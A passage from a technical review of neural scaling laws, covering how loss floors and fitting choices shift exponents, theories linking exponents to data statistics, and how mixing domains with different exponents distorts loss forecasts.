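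Omitting the floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did, changes the exponent far more. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), this changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for six Pythia models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives compute exponents of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one for the same losses. The fit without a floor still explained 96% of the variance, so a high R² doesn't guarantee a correct exponent.

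The same weakness affects κ. By the fitted law, the excess loss on FineWeb-Edu fell from about 1.6 nats at the smallest compute budget to 0.5 at the largest one in the fits. If the floor for code were 0.05 nats lower than the estimated 0.85, κ over that range would be 1.00 instead of 1.10, and code would have the same exponents as web text. For the 3.3-billion-parameter model, the two versions predict losses on code of about 0.97 and 0.99. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that a straight line between the two losses extrapolates substantially worse than a curve, which favours a real difference in exponents, but they had only one run of that size per corpus. Where their fits fail, they say the likely reason is a poor estimate of the floor.

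### Formula, tokenizer and training schedule

The fitted exponents depend on the formula, as the last two columns of the table of corpora show. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to the same runs, the floors moved by at most 0.04 nats, but α for code rose from 0.45 to 0.55. The order of the corpora by β also changed, with StarCoder highest under one formula and FineWeb-Edu highest under the other. Under both formulas, however, α is higher for code and mathematics than for web text, by 0.03 to 0.05 in one set of fits and by 0.06 to 0.12 in the other.

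The runs behind the Chinchilla law are another example. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that exponents are fixed, with a data exponent of 1/3, and that researchers should try to explain the coefficients instead. In support, it reports a fit to these runs that leaves the exponents free and gives a data exponent of 0.34 ± 0.01. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 0.37. Bryant and Liu used a formula that caps the loss at the level of random guessing and adds a third term, which grows with model size and shrinks with data. Their data exponent was 1.30, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 5.11, because the third term can account for much of the loss that the data term would otherwise explain. Their formula nevertheless predicted the most expensive runs better than the Chinchilla law, with a typical error of 0.8% compared with 2.3%, so accurate predictions are not evidence that an individual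 exponent is meaningful.

Differences in training can change the fitted exponents more than differences in corpus. Bryant and Liu fitted their formula to two public sets of runs on the same web collection, RefinedWeb. One gave an α of 0.33 and a β of 0.42, and the other an α of 0.12 and a β of 0.83. The two sets differed in tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and range of scales. The uncertainty intervals are wide and overlap, but the gap between the two sets' exponents is several times larger than the gap between code and web text in the six-corpus study.

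Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, examined such choices by surveying 51 papers on scaling laws and refitting three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time. Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of tuning it for each, greatly changed the fitted law. Dropping the largest models substantially shifted the best ratio of tokens to parameters. When they started the fitting procedure from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had published, it returned almost the same constants, although a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Only 28 of the 51 papers describe how they fitted their curves, and only 19 provide analysis code, so readers often can't check whether an unusual exponent comes from the data or from the procedure.

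### An exponent that may change with model size

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictable Scale* that β falls as models grow, even when the training data stay the same. They trained about 1,000 models, most of them on one mixture of roughly 80% English web text with some code, books, papers and encyclopedia articles.

The method behind the Farseer scaling law estimates the exponent β without estimating the floor. For each model size, it takes the loss after D tokens and subtracts the loss after 1.41D tokens. The floor and the model-size penalty cancel, and if the data penalty is a power law, the difference shrinks as D^−β. On log-log axes the differences fell on nearly straight lines, whose slopes give β for each model size. In Farseer, which was built from these slopes, β is about 0.42 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters and 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion, so doubling the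 data would remove about 25% of the data penalty for the small model and 14% for the large one. Across six test cases beyond the fitted grid, including a model with 25 billion parameters, Farseer had an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla law.

If that is right, β varies more with model size on one mixture than it does between code and web text. However, Bryant and Liu fitted the same runs about as well, or slightly better, with fixed exponents. On the runs that used the most compute, their typical error was 0.5%, against 0.7% for Farseer. In their fit, the slope of the data-dependent part of the loss, measured at 20 billion tokens, falls only from about 0.28 to 0.24 over the same range of model sizes. It falls because the third term in their formula grows with model size and shrinks slowly with data. The runs show that model size and data interact, but they do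 not settle whether the exponent changes.

If β drifts with model size, a single β fitted to models of many sizes is an average over those sizes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained the same range of sizes on all six corpora, so any such drift should affect each corpus's exponent in much the same way. Exponents from different papers may differ partly because the papers used different ranges of sizes.

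## Why would the data decide the exponent?

The same corpus can give different exponents under different formulas and training schedules, so curve fitting alone can't establish that an exponent comes from the data. Several theories each derive the exponent from one statistical property of the data, so researchers can measure that property and the exponent separately and compare them. In all of these theories, the exponent reflects how much is left to learn once a model has learned the easiest part.

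### The number of directions in which the data vary

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treated a network as a tool for approximating an unknown smooth function of d variables. Suppose the model cuts the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length s and fits a separate linear approximation in each. A unit cube holds s^−d of them. If the model can afford about one small cube per parameter, then N = s^−d, or s = N^(−1/d). Inside a small cube, a linear approximation to a smooth function misses by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy behaves the same way, because the excess loss grows with the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities. The result is

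α ≈ 4/d

Halving s divides the excess loss by 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 8 times as many for d = 3 and about a million times as many for d = 20.

Here d is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent directions of variation that matter for the task. It is usually far smaller than the number of raw input values. A 32×32 colour photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, but realistic photographs fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all such lists. That region is the data manifold in the paper's title.

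To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan generated data from random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between each of the students' activation vectors and its nearest neighbours, and found that 4/α was close to d. They also trained students on the sum of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the teachers' dimensions, but the exponent matched the six-input teacher alone, because when a task splits into independent parts, the part with the most dimensions sets the exponent.

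The formula also fitted CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but it fitted language less well. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues implies a d of about 53, whereas the activations of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters had a dimension above 90. The theory requires only that α be at least 4/d, because functions with special structure are easier to approximate, and 0.076 is above 4/90. But that exponent came from a fit without a floor, and the refitted Chinchilla α of 0.35 implies a d of about 11, which is much further from the measured dimension. Text may not have a single dimension either. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of only about 7 among the 1,024 tokens of one passage.

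Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of data. With D examples scattered over a d-dimensional region, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). For a smooth function, the loss generally falls as the fourth power of that distance, so β is also about 4/d.

Bahri and colleagues separated this "resolution-limited" regime from a "variance-limited" one, in which the training set is already very large relative to the model. There, the remaining error comes from random variation in the sample, so the loss approaches its infinite-data value as 1/D. This exponent of 1 doesn't depend on the data, and they measured values close to 1 across several image datasets, architectures and loss functions. The exponent can therefore depend on the data only in the resolution-limited regime, where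 the model is still resolving new structure and where they place most practical training.

In the resolution-limited regime, their experiments with artificial teachers of 2 to 9 dimensions matched 4/d closely, but the relation was less clear on real image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but did not visibly change the data exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly, as did switching datasets. They suggest that a network mostly learns the structure of its inputs, with the labels playing a smaller part. The distinction between inputs and labels nearly disappears in next-token prediction, since each token is first a target and then part of the input for the next one.

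The theory also gives a reason why Henighan and colleagues found smaller model-size exponents for larger pictures. The formula gives a d of about 17 for 8×8 pictures and about 31 for 32×32 pictures, which have sixteen times as many pixels. More pixels add directions of variation, but far fewer than one each, because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

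A sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious smooth surface for a model to divide into regions. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a theory that doesn't need one in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model either has a given skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first.

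Suppose that skill number k is the relevant one in a share of predictions proportional to k^−a, with a greater than 1, and that each missing skill adds the same amount of loss whenever it is needed. After a model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss is proportional to the total share of the rest:

Σ k^−a over all k > n ≈ n^−(a−1) / (a−1)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. The excess loss then falls as N^−(a−1), so α = a − 1. For data, suppose a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. Skill n appears about D × n^−a times in D tokens, so the model can learn skills up to n ∝ D^(1/a). Substituting this into the excess loss gives β = (a−1)/a.

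With a = 1.4, α is 0.40 and β is 0.29. A model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills, and its excess loss falls by 60%. With ten times the data, it learns only about five times as many, because each new skill is rarer than the last, and the excess loss falls by 48%. With a = 1.1, rare skills make up much more of the total, and ten times the parameters reduces the excess loss by only 21%.

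The number of parameters each skill takes up, the number of examples needed to learn it and the loss added by missing it affect only the coefficients. Two corpora with the same a but different kinds of skills would therefore have parallel curves, which is close to what Brandfonbrener and colleagues found for text.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input named a subtask and gave a string of 100 bits, and the network had to predict whether the sum of three particular bits, different for each subtask, was odd or even. The frequency of subtask k was proportional to k^−1.4. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average over hundreds of sudden drops in loss was a smooth power law. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29, partly because rare subtasks took less extra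 time to learn than the theory assumes.

For real language they used the Pythia models, whose loss fell as N^−0.083, which implies a = 1.083. To look for the skills themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and grouped those with similar loss gradients. Many groups had a recognisable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08.

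The reported uncertainty is 0.2 or more, so the test can't rule out much. On the artificial task, where the true power was −1.4, the same method returned −1.1. The prediction is also doubtful, because 0.083 comes from a fit without a floor. With a floor, the predicted power becomes about −1.15, somewhat closer to the measurement.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. The loss on most individual tokens fell gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only if most tokens depend on many skills at once.

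The data exponent β is a more serious problem. The theory predicts that β = α/(1+α), so β must be smaller than α. The original Chinchilla fit had an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.28, close to the predicted 0.25, and Michaud and colleagues counted it as slightly in their favour. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues removed that support, because its α of 0.35 implies a β of 0.26 but its fitted β is 0.37.

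*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a variant for adaptive optimizers, which rescale each parameter's updates and are used to train nearly all language models. In this variant, the time to learn the first n skills grows in proportion to n, even though later skills are rarer. More steps then help as much as more parameters, so the two exponents, α and β, are equal.

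### Regression on data with many weak directions

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, reached the same pair of exponents from a different starting point, with a proof. Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. The inputs vary along infinitely many directions, and the variance along direction i is i^−a, so the first few directions carry most of the variation and the rest form a long tail. A model with N parameters sees only N random combinations of the features, and it trains on each of D examples once. The expected loss is a floor set by noise in the answers, plus two terms:

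excess loss ≈ A/N^(a−1) + B/D^((a−1)/a)

A model learns a direction once the number of examples D times the direction's variance is large enough, which happens for roughly the first D^(1/a) directions. A model with N parameters can represent only about N directions. The excess loss is the variance in the directions the model hasn't learned, the same sum as for the missing skills. The team simulated this process and fitted the Chinchilla law to the results. For a = 1.5, the fitted exponents for N and D were 0.54 and 0.34, and the predicted values were 0.50 and 0.33. For a = 2, the fitted exponents were 1.07 and 0.49, and the predicted values were 1.00 and 0.50.

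The proof also explains why scaling laws have no term for an error that standard statistical theory includes. This error grows with model size, because a larger model has more freedom to fit noise. Lin and colleagues showed that training on each example once keeps it smaller than the other two errors. They suggest that this is why single-pass training follows a cleaner law than runs that repeat their data.

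The result requires a power law in the data. If the variance instead decays as 1/i with a logarithmic correction, the excess loss falls only as a power of the logarithm of N and D, far more slowly than any power law.

The exponents also depend on a second statistic, b. Lin and colleagues let the part of the answer that depends on direction i shrink as i^−b, so a larger b means an easier task. When b is no larger than a, the exponents become b − 1 for model size and (b−1)/a for data. Two sources with identical inputs could then scale differently if their answers depend on different directions. Merging image classes, as Bahri and colleagues did, would leave the exponent unchanged only if it also left b unchanged.

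Even with the best choice of learning rate, the data exponent β cannot exceed α/(1+α) in this theory for exponents in the range seen on text. In the Chinchilla-law fits by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, β exceeds that limit for all six corpora. On FineWeb-Edu, for instance, α is 0.45, which caps β at 0.31, but the fitted β is 0.45.

Bahri and colleagues had derived α = β for a similar linear model trained to convergence on a fixed dataset. That equality fits web text better, even though language models normally see their data once. Lin and colleagues prove their result only for plain gradient descent and leave the case of adaptive optimizers open. If the optimizer accounts for the gap, the data determine how much a model gains from each additional skill, while the training method helps determine how many tokens the model needs to learn it.

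### Reading the exponent off the text

None of these theories predicts a language model's exponent from measurements of the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measured properties of a corpus.

One property of the data is how much context helps prediction. The average loss of a perfect predictor that sees the previous n tokens falls towards a limit as n grows, and the remaining gap is proportional to n^−g. The other property is how quickly the correlation between tokens falls with distance. For tokens n positions apart, it shrinks as n^−c.

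A model has to detect these correlations in a finite sample. With D tokens, the random error in an estimated correlation is about D^(−1/2), so the correlation at distance n stands out only if n^−c is larger than that. The model can therefore use context up to a horizon of about D^(1/(2c)) tokens. If it quickly makes good use of everything within the horizon, the excess loss is the cost of the context beyond it, which is the horizon raised to the power −g. This gives

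β = g/(2c)

| Corpus | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

To check the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasingly large slices of each corpus, using models large enough that model size did not limit performance. They estimated the observed exponent from the first few points of each learning curve, then repeated the fit with more points. On TinyStories, the 95% interval of the observed exponent overlapped the predicted range for fits of up to 10 of the first 12 points. On WikiText, it did so for all 8.

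They also plotted the loss separately for each context length. Once rescaled by the two statistics, the curves roughly overlapped, as expected if more data mainly lets a model use longer contexts.

The match is impressive for a formula with no constant fitted to the learning curves, but not all of its inputs come from counting tokens. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so the team estimated g from the losses of trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that g describes the text rather than the architecture.

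The predicted exponents are also much smaller than the 0.37 to 0.45 that other teams fitted for web text. The main reason is probably that those fits include a loss floor, while the learning curves in this study show the whole test loss. The fairer comparison is with the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured without a floor.

The numbers are weak evidence that the two corpora differ, because the predictions are 0.044 apart with a combined uncertainty of about 0.03. The tests also cover only a few tens of tokens of context. On WikiText, correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts. By the TinyStories figures, a model would need about 3,300 times as many training tokens to use contexts 100 times longer. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for training sets of trillions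 of tokens.

### Power-law curves from data without power laws

Most of these explanations derive a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether that assumption is necessary by training two-layer transformers on sequences of nodes from random walks. The walks run over a network of 8,192 nodes with randomly placed links, and each step goes to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. Neither the node frequencies nor the step probabilities follow a power law, and correlations decay exponentially. The loss still followed power laws in both model size and amount of data, and these fitted far better than exponential curves.

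The team then generated text closer to real language, first from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it, and then from small transformers trained on web text. The table gives the average exponents for these sources, measured with two-layer models and fits that include a floor.

| Training sequences | Estimated floor (nats) | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
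|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | – | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | – | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the text became more structured, the floor fell and the exponent for model size dropped from 0.98 to 0.50. Almost all of that drop came from giving the generator more than one token of context. The data exponent stayed within about 0.1 of 0.5. Two random graphs with no power laws had different exponents, so a difference in exponent between two sources does not imply that their power laws differ.

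The random-walk result is evidence against the claim that power laws in the data are necessary, but it leaves open whether they set the exponents for natural text. Learning a random walk amounts to filling in a table of probabilities. Counting steps would give an excess loss that falls as 1/D, the variance-limited rate, but the transformers learned more slowly, with exponents of 0.68 and 0.75. The team suggests that power laws may develop in a model's internal activations even when the data have none.

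They also doubt that the data alone determine the exponent. Small models often do poorly because training fails to find a good solution that they could represent, so improving training separately for each size might weaken or even remove the power law in model size. In their own runs on real web text, the model-size exponent changed with the training setup. It was 0.35 with a common way of scaling initial weights and learning rates to model width, and 0.50 with a newer one called maximal update parameterization, but the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size.

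### Two sources with different statistics

The theories conflict on what must differ between two sources for their losses to fall at different rates, and on how the difference should appear.

| Theory | What must differ | α | β | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | d | 4/d | 4/d | C^0.5 |
| Skills by frequency | a | a − 1 | (a−1)/a | C^(1/(a+1)) |
| Regression with task difficulty (b ≤ a) | a or b | b − 1 | (b−1)/a | C^(1/(a+1)) |
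| Context horizon | g or c | no prediction | g/(2c) | no prediction |

Modest differences in these statistics greatly change the compute needed to reduce loss. In the dimension theory, halving the excess loss takes 32 times as much compute for a source with d = 10 and about 1,000 times as much for one with d = 20. In the skills theory, it takes 32 times as much for a = 1.5 and about 200 times as much for a = 1.3. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* builds on the skills and regression theories to model several domains at once.

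The last column of the table gives a way to tell the theories apart. If dimension decides the exponent, the compute-optimal split between model size and tokens should be the same for every source, however fast its loss falls. If skill frequencies decide it, more of any added compute should go to tokens for sources whose loss falls faster. The Chinchilla-law fits to code and web text somewhat favour the skills explanation, since the best model size grew slightly more slowly for code. The fits by Khandelwal and colleagues somewhat favour the dimension explanation, because text and vision had the same split despite very different exponents.

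The audio results of Khandelwal and colleagues fit none of these theories. The data exponent β is well above the model-size exponent α, whereas the two are equal under the dimension theory and β is smaller under the skills and regression theories. Either the audio fit is wrong, which is possible because its smaller refits were unstable, or something outside these theories helps set the exponents.

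## What happens to the total loss when domains with different exponents are mixed?

If domains with different exponents are mixed with fixed weights and don't affect one another, the total loss is not a power law, although it can look very much like one over a modest range of scales. This follows from simple arithmetic, whatever sets each domain's exponent.

### Adding up power laws

Suppose a model is so large that only the amount of data limits it, and its loss on each domain depends only on the tokens from that domain. A run on D tokens contains h_i D tokens from domain i, so the loss on that domain is E_i + B_i/(h_i D)^(β_i). Weighting the domain losses by h gives the total:

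L(D) = E + Σ c_i D^(−β_i), with E = Σ h_i E_i and c_i = h_i^(1−β_i) B_i

The domains' loss floors combine into one, and the excess loss above it is a weighted sum of power laws in dataset size D. The mixture weights affect only the floor and the coefficients of the power laws. The same form holds for model size, with exponents α in place of β.

Real domains interact. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* that, in a regression model, two datasets together can give a larger exponent than either gives alone if their statistics and relative sizes are right. The plain sum of single-domain laws is still the usual baseline. Aghajanyan and colleagues, for example, started their two-domain formula with the average of two single-domain laws and then added interaction terms.

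Shukor and colleagues found weak evidence against the assumption that the weights change only the coefficients. When they raised the share of image captions from 30% to 40%, the exponent for captions rose from 0.056 to 0.061, while changing the share of text hardly moved the exponent for text. The evidence is weak because exponents this small suggest a fit without a floor, and in such a fit a change in the coefficient alone would also move the fitted exponent.

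To find the local exponent, write R for the excess loss and s_i for the share of it that comes from domain i. Differentiating ln R with respect to ln D and reversing the sign gives

b(D) = Σ s_i β_i

The local exponent b is the average of the domain exponents, weighted by how much excess loss each domain still has. A power law needs a constant b, but the shares keep changing. A domain whose exponent is above the average loses share, and one below the average gains it. Differentiating again gives

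db/d(ln D) = −Σ s_i (β_i − b)²

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the exponents, so b falls at every scale unless all the exponents are equal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proves this for any positive sum of power laws. That paper is about the effort needed to keep models safe as they grow, but the algebra is the same once the sign of the exponents is reversed.

The weights in the average can differ greatly from the mixture weights. A domain with few tokens can account for most of the remaining excess loss, and its exponent then largely determines the slope of the whole curve.

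### Two domains, worked through

If two equally weighted domains have excess losses of x^−0.32 and x^−0.11, where x is the amount of data relative to the first run, the total excess loss is the average of the two. Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted these data exponents to code and to captioned images, respectively. The fits are doubtful, but they serve as an illustration.

| Data, x | Fast domain | Slow domain | Mixture | Slow domain's share of the excess | Local exponent |
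|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.215 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.776 | 0.627 | 62% | 0.190 |
| 100 | 0.229 | 0.603 | 0.416 | 72% | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.468 | 0.289 | 81% | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.363 | 0.208 | 87% | 0.137 |

The local exponent starts midway between 0.32 and 0.11 and drifts towards 0.11, because the slow domain makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. That share reaches 99% only when the data have grown about three billion-fold, so the exponent would still be changing in any run a developer could afford.

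A domain whose loss falls slowly eventually matters even if its initial share of the loss is small. If it accounted for only 10% of the excess loss in the first run, it would account for half with about 35,000 times as much data.

Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws*, study a type of regression trained on pooled data and conclude that the slowest domain sets the exponent of the whole mixture. They tested this only on synthetic data, with two domains weighted 60% and 40%. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, state that the exponent of a model of text and images must lie between the exponents for each alone. They give no proof, and their loss includes an interaction between text and images, which can push the slope outside that range. The bound does hold for a plain sum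 of the two losses, because the slope of the sum is an average of the two slopes.

### Two forecasts that miss in opposite directions

Suppose a developer has runs at x = 1, 10 and 100 and wants to know the loss at x = 10,000. In the example, the true excess loss at x = 10,000 is 0.208.

The simplest forecast is a pure power law through the runs at x = 1 and x = 100. The excess loss fell to 0.416 over the first hundredfold increase in data, so the power law predicts that it will fall by the same factor over the next, to 0.416² = 0.173. This forecast is 17% too low. The developer would actually need about 40,000 times the data of the first run to reach 0.173, four times as much as planned.

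The other common choice is a power law with a free floor, fitted through all three runs. When the runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and have losses y₀, y₁ and y₂, the fitted floor is

F = (y₀y₂ − y₁²) / (y₀ + y₂ − 2y₁)

The mixture's excess loss has no positive floor, since both domains' excess losses fall towards zero, but fitting a floor to losses of 1, 0.6274 and 0.4158 gives 0.0221/0.1609, or 0.138. The fitted exponent is 0.25, higher than the local exponent anywhere in the table. At x = 10,000, the forecast loss of 0.227 is 9% too high, and the mixture would reach that loss with about half as much data. At about 240,000 times the first run's data, the mixture's loss would drop below the fitted floor.

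These errors are in the same direction for every mixture of this kind. A sum of power laws with different exponents curves upwards on log-log axes, so a straight line through two points on the curve falls below it at larger scales. Canale shows that a least-squares line fitted to any number of points also underestimates the loss beyond the last one.

When the floor is free, the fitted curve crosses the true curve at all three runs. The difference between the curves is a weighted sum of powers of x. With its terms ordered by exponent, such a sum can cross zero at most as many times as its coefficients change sign. Here the limit is three, so the curves cross nowhere else. Three crossings are possible only if the fitted floor is above the true one, so the forecast is too high beyond the last run.

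Adding a real floor to the example would not change this, because a constant is a power law with an exponent of zero, just like a domain that never improves. Therefore, if the losses contained no noise, the true value would lie between the predictions of a power law fitted without a floor and one fitted with a free floor.

Both errors may be undetectable in the runs themselves. The pure power law misses the run at x = 10 by 0.017, which, if the excess losses are in nats, is within the run-to-run spread of 0.027 nats that Bryant and Liu measured. The law with the free floor passes through all three runs and stays within about 0.001 of the true curve between them. If the true floor were 2 nats, the errors at x = 10,000 would be 1.6% and 0.9% of the total loss, which many papers would report as a good fit.

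One extra run at x = 1,000 would not reliably show which law is closer. The true excess loss there is 0.289, and the two laws predict 0.268 and 0.296. Both predictions are off by less than the noise between runs, so the developer would have to repeat the run several times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends such tests, with repeated runs and some scales held out of the fit, because a trend in the errors can reveal a changing slope before a developer commits a larger budget.

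Real language-model runs show the same pattern. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that a single power law with a floor underestimated the loss at small scales and overestimated it at large ones, and that a sum of two power laws fitted better. The estimated floor was 1.04 nats with the single law and 0.11 with the two-term law. The lower figure is implausible for text, since other fits to web text put the floor near 2 nats, and the slower of the two terms may account for some of the irreducible loss. The bend in the loss curve matches what a mixture of domains would produce, but the paper does not trace it to the mixture, and an optimizer that behaves differently at small and large scales could also cause it.

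In *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for Chinchilla-type laws that fitted four published sets of runs at least as well as the law the standard fitting procedure returned. At 300 times the largest training compute, these laws disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of the disagreement arose because the standard procedure stopped short of the best fit. But on synthetic data, two laws within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend forecasting with the whole range of near-best laws instead of a single one. That range covers only laws of the Chinchilla form, so the true curve of a mixture can still fall outside it.

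### When one power law is good enough

The drift formula also limits how wrong a single power law can be. If the largest and smallest domain exponents differ by r, their variance is at most r²/4. Suppose the floor is known and a developer draws a power law through the smallest and largest runs. Let w be the natural logarithm of the ratio between their scales, and h the natural logarithm of the further increase in scale that the forecast covers. Then

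ln(true excess loss / forecast) ≤ (r²/8) × h × (h + w)

The table shows the largest possible shortfall for runs that span a hundredfold range of data.

| Domains | Gap between data exponents | 10 times beyond the largest run | 100 times beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six text corpora, including code and mathematics (Brandfonbrener and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Text and vision (Khandelwal and colleagues) | 0.17 | 6% | 17% |
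| Code and captioned images (Aghajanyan and colleagues) | 0.21 | 9% | 26% |

The percentages are upper limits on how far the true excess loss can exceed the forecast. In the worked example, it exceeds the forecast by 20%, against a limit of 26%. The error grows with the square of the exponent gap and roughly with the square of the extrapolation distance, so halving either one cuts the error to about a quarter.

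For mixtures of text, the curvature from mixing is therefore negligible compared with the uncertainty about the loss floor. This is consistent with Marin's successful single-curve forecast for a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For a mixture that includes images or audio, a single power law is reasonable for extrapolating about tenfold but risky for extrapolating a hundredfold.

Even when the exponents are equal, a long extrapolation can fail because the loss floor is uncertain. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs each, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. These laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, but the estimated floors varied widely between samples, and the floor determines the forecast at larger scales.

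### Curves that cross

Different exponents also complicate the choice between two datasets. Suppose a developer trains on each in turn and measures both models on the same target domain, and that the two curves have the same floor. The excess losses are B₁/D^(β₁) and B₂/D^(β₂), and they are equal at

D* = (B₁/B₂)^(1/(β₁−β₂))

If dataset 1 has the larger exponent and the larger coefficient, its excess loss is higher than dataset 2's below D* and lower above it. If the exponents are 0.32 and 0.11, and dataset 1 has twice the excess loss of dataset 2 in the first run, the curves cross when the data have grown 27-fold. A developer who compared the datasets at 10 times the first run's size would choose dataset 2, although dataset 1 would have the lower excess loss at 100 times the first run's size.

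It is much harder to predict where the curves cross than to show that they can. The amount of data at the crossing, relative to the first run, is the starting ratio raised to the power of one over the gap between the exponents, so a small error in the gap changes the prediction enormously. If the gap is 0.05 and the starting ratio is again two, the curves cross at about a million times the first run's data. With a gap of 0.07 they cross at about 20,000 times, and with a gap of 0.03 at about 10 billion times. A fitted β can easily be off by 0.02, so for two text corpora with similar exponents the estimate is close to useless.

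The floors can also make the loss curves cross. Even if the exponents are equal, a dataset with a lower floor for the target domain eventually gives a lower loss, but small runs provide little information about floors. *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that comparing models by extrapolating their scaling laws far enough amounts to comparing estimates of the floor.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) fitted a power law with a floor to small runs of two training recipes. The fits predicted that the recipes' ranking would reverse at between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops of compute (an exaflop here is 10^18 arithmetic operations), but it reversed at between 200 and 300. One recipe departed from its predicted curve before a tenfold extrapolation, and the other before a thirtyfold one.

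Learning curves for different methods also often cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead when data were scarce. These cases compare methods on the same data, so they do not show how often the ranking of two training corpora changes with scale. Measuring that requires runs at more than one scale.

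## Which formulas predict loss from the proportions of the mixture?

A developer could use the sum of single-domain scaling laws to choose the mixture weights, but that sum leaves out what a model learns about one domain from another, and its predicted loss on a domain goes to infinity as that domain's share goes to zero. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several formulas that take the weights as their main input, usually for a fixed model size. The formulas differ mainly in how they treat small shares and in whether the mixture can change the scaling exponent.

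### One exponent for every mixture

Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, used the theory of optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with which measurements pin down unknown quantities most cheaply. Linear regression shows the idea. Suppose that n training examples come from several sources, with a share h_j from source j, and that the model has to estimate one unknown number for each direction in which the inputs vary. An average example from source j adds c_ij units of information about direction i. Information adds up across examples, so the model ends up with n × Σ_j c_ij h_j units about direction i, and its expected squared error along that direction is proportional to the reciprocal. If all the sources vary along the same directions, the total error is

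error ∝ (1/n) × Σ_i 1/(Σ_j c_ij h_j)

The sum is a ratio of polynomials in the shares. It stays finite when a source's share is zero, provided that other sources carry some information about the same directions. The number of examples and the mixture enter as separate factors, so changing the mixture moves the learning curve up or down without changing its slope.

Hashimoto's law keeps this separation. Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*, refitted it in the form

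log L = Σ_i 1/(Σ_j c_ij h_j) + b log D

Here the rational function gives the logarithm of the loss, but b still does not depend on h, so ten times the data multiplies the loss by 10^b for every mixture. Kang and colleagues name this single exponent as one of the law's main weaknesses.

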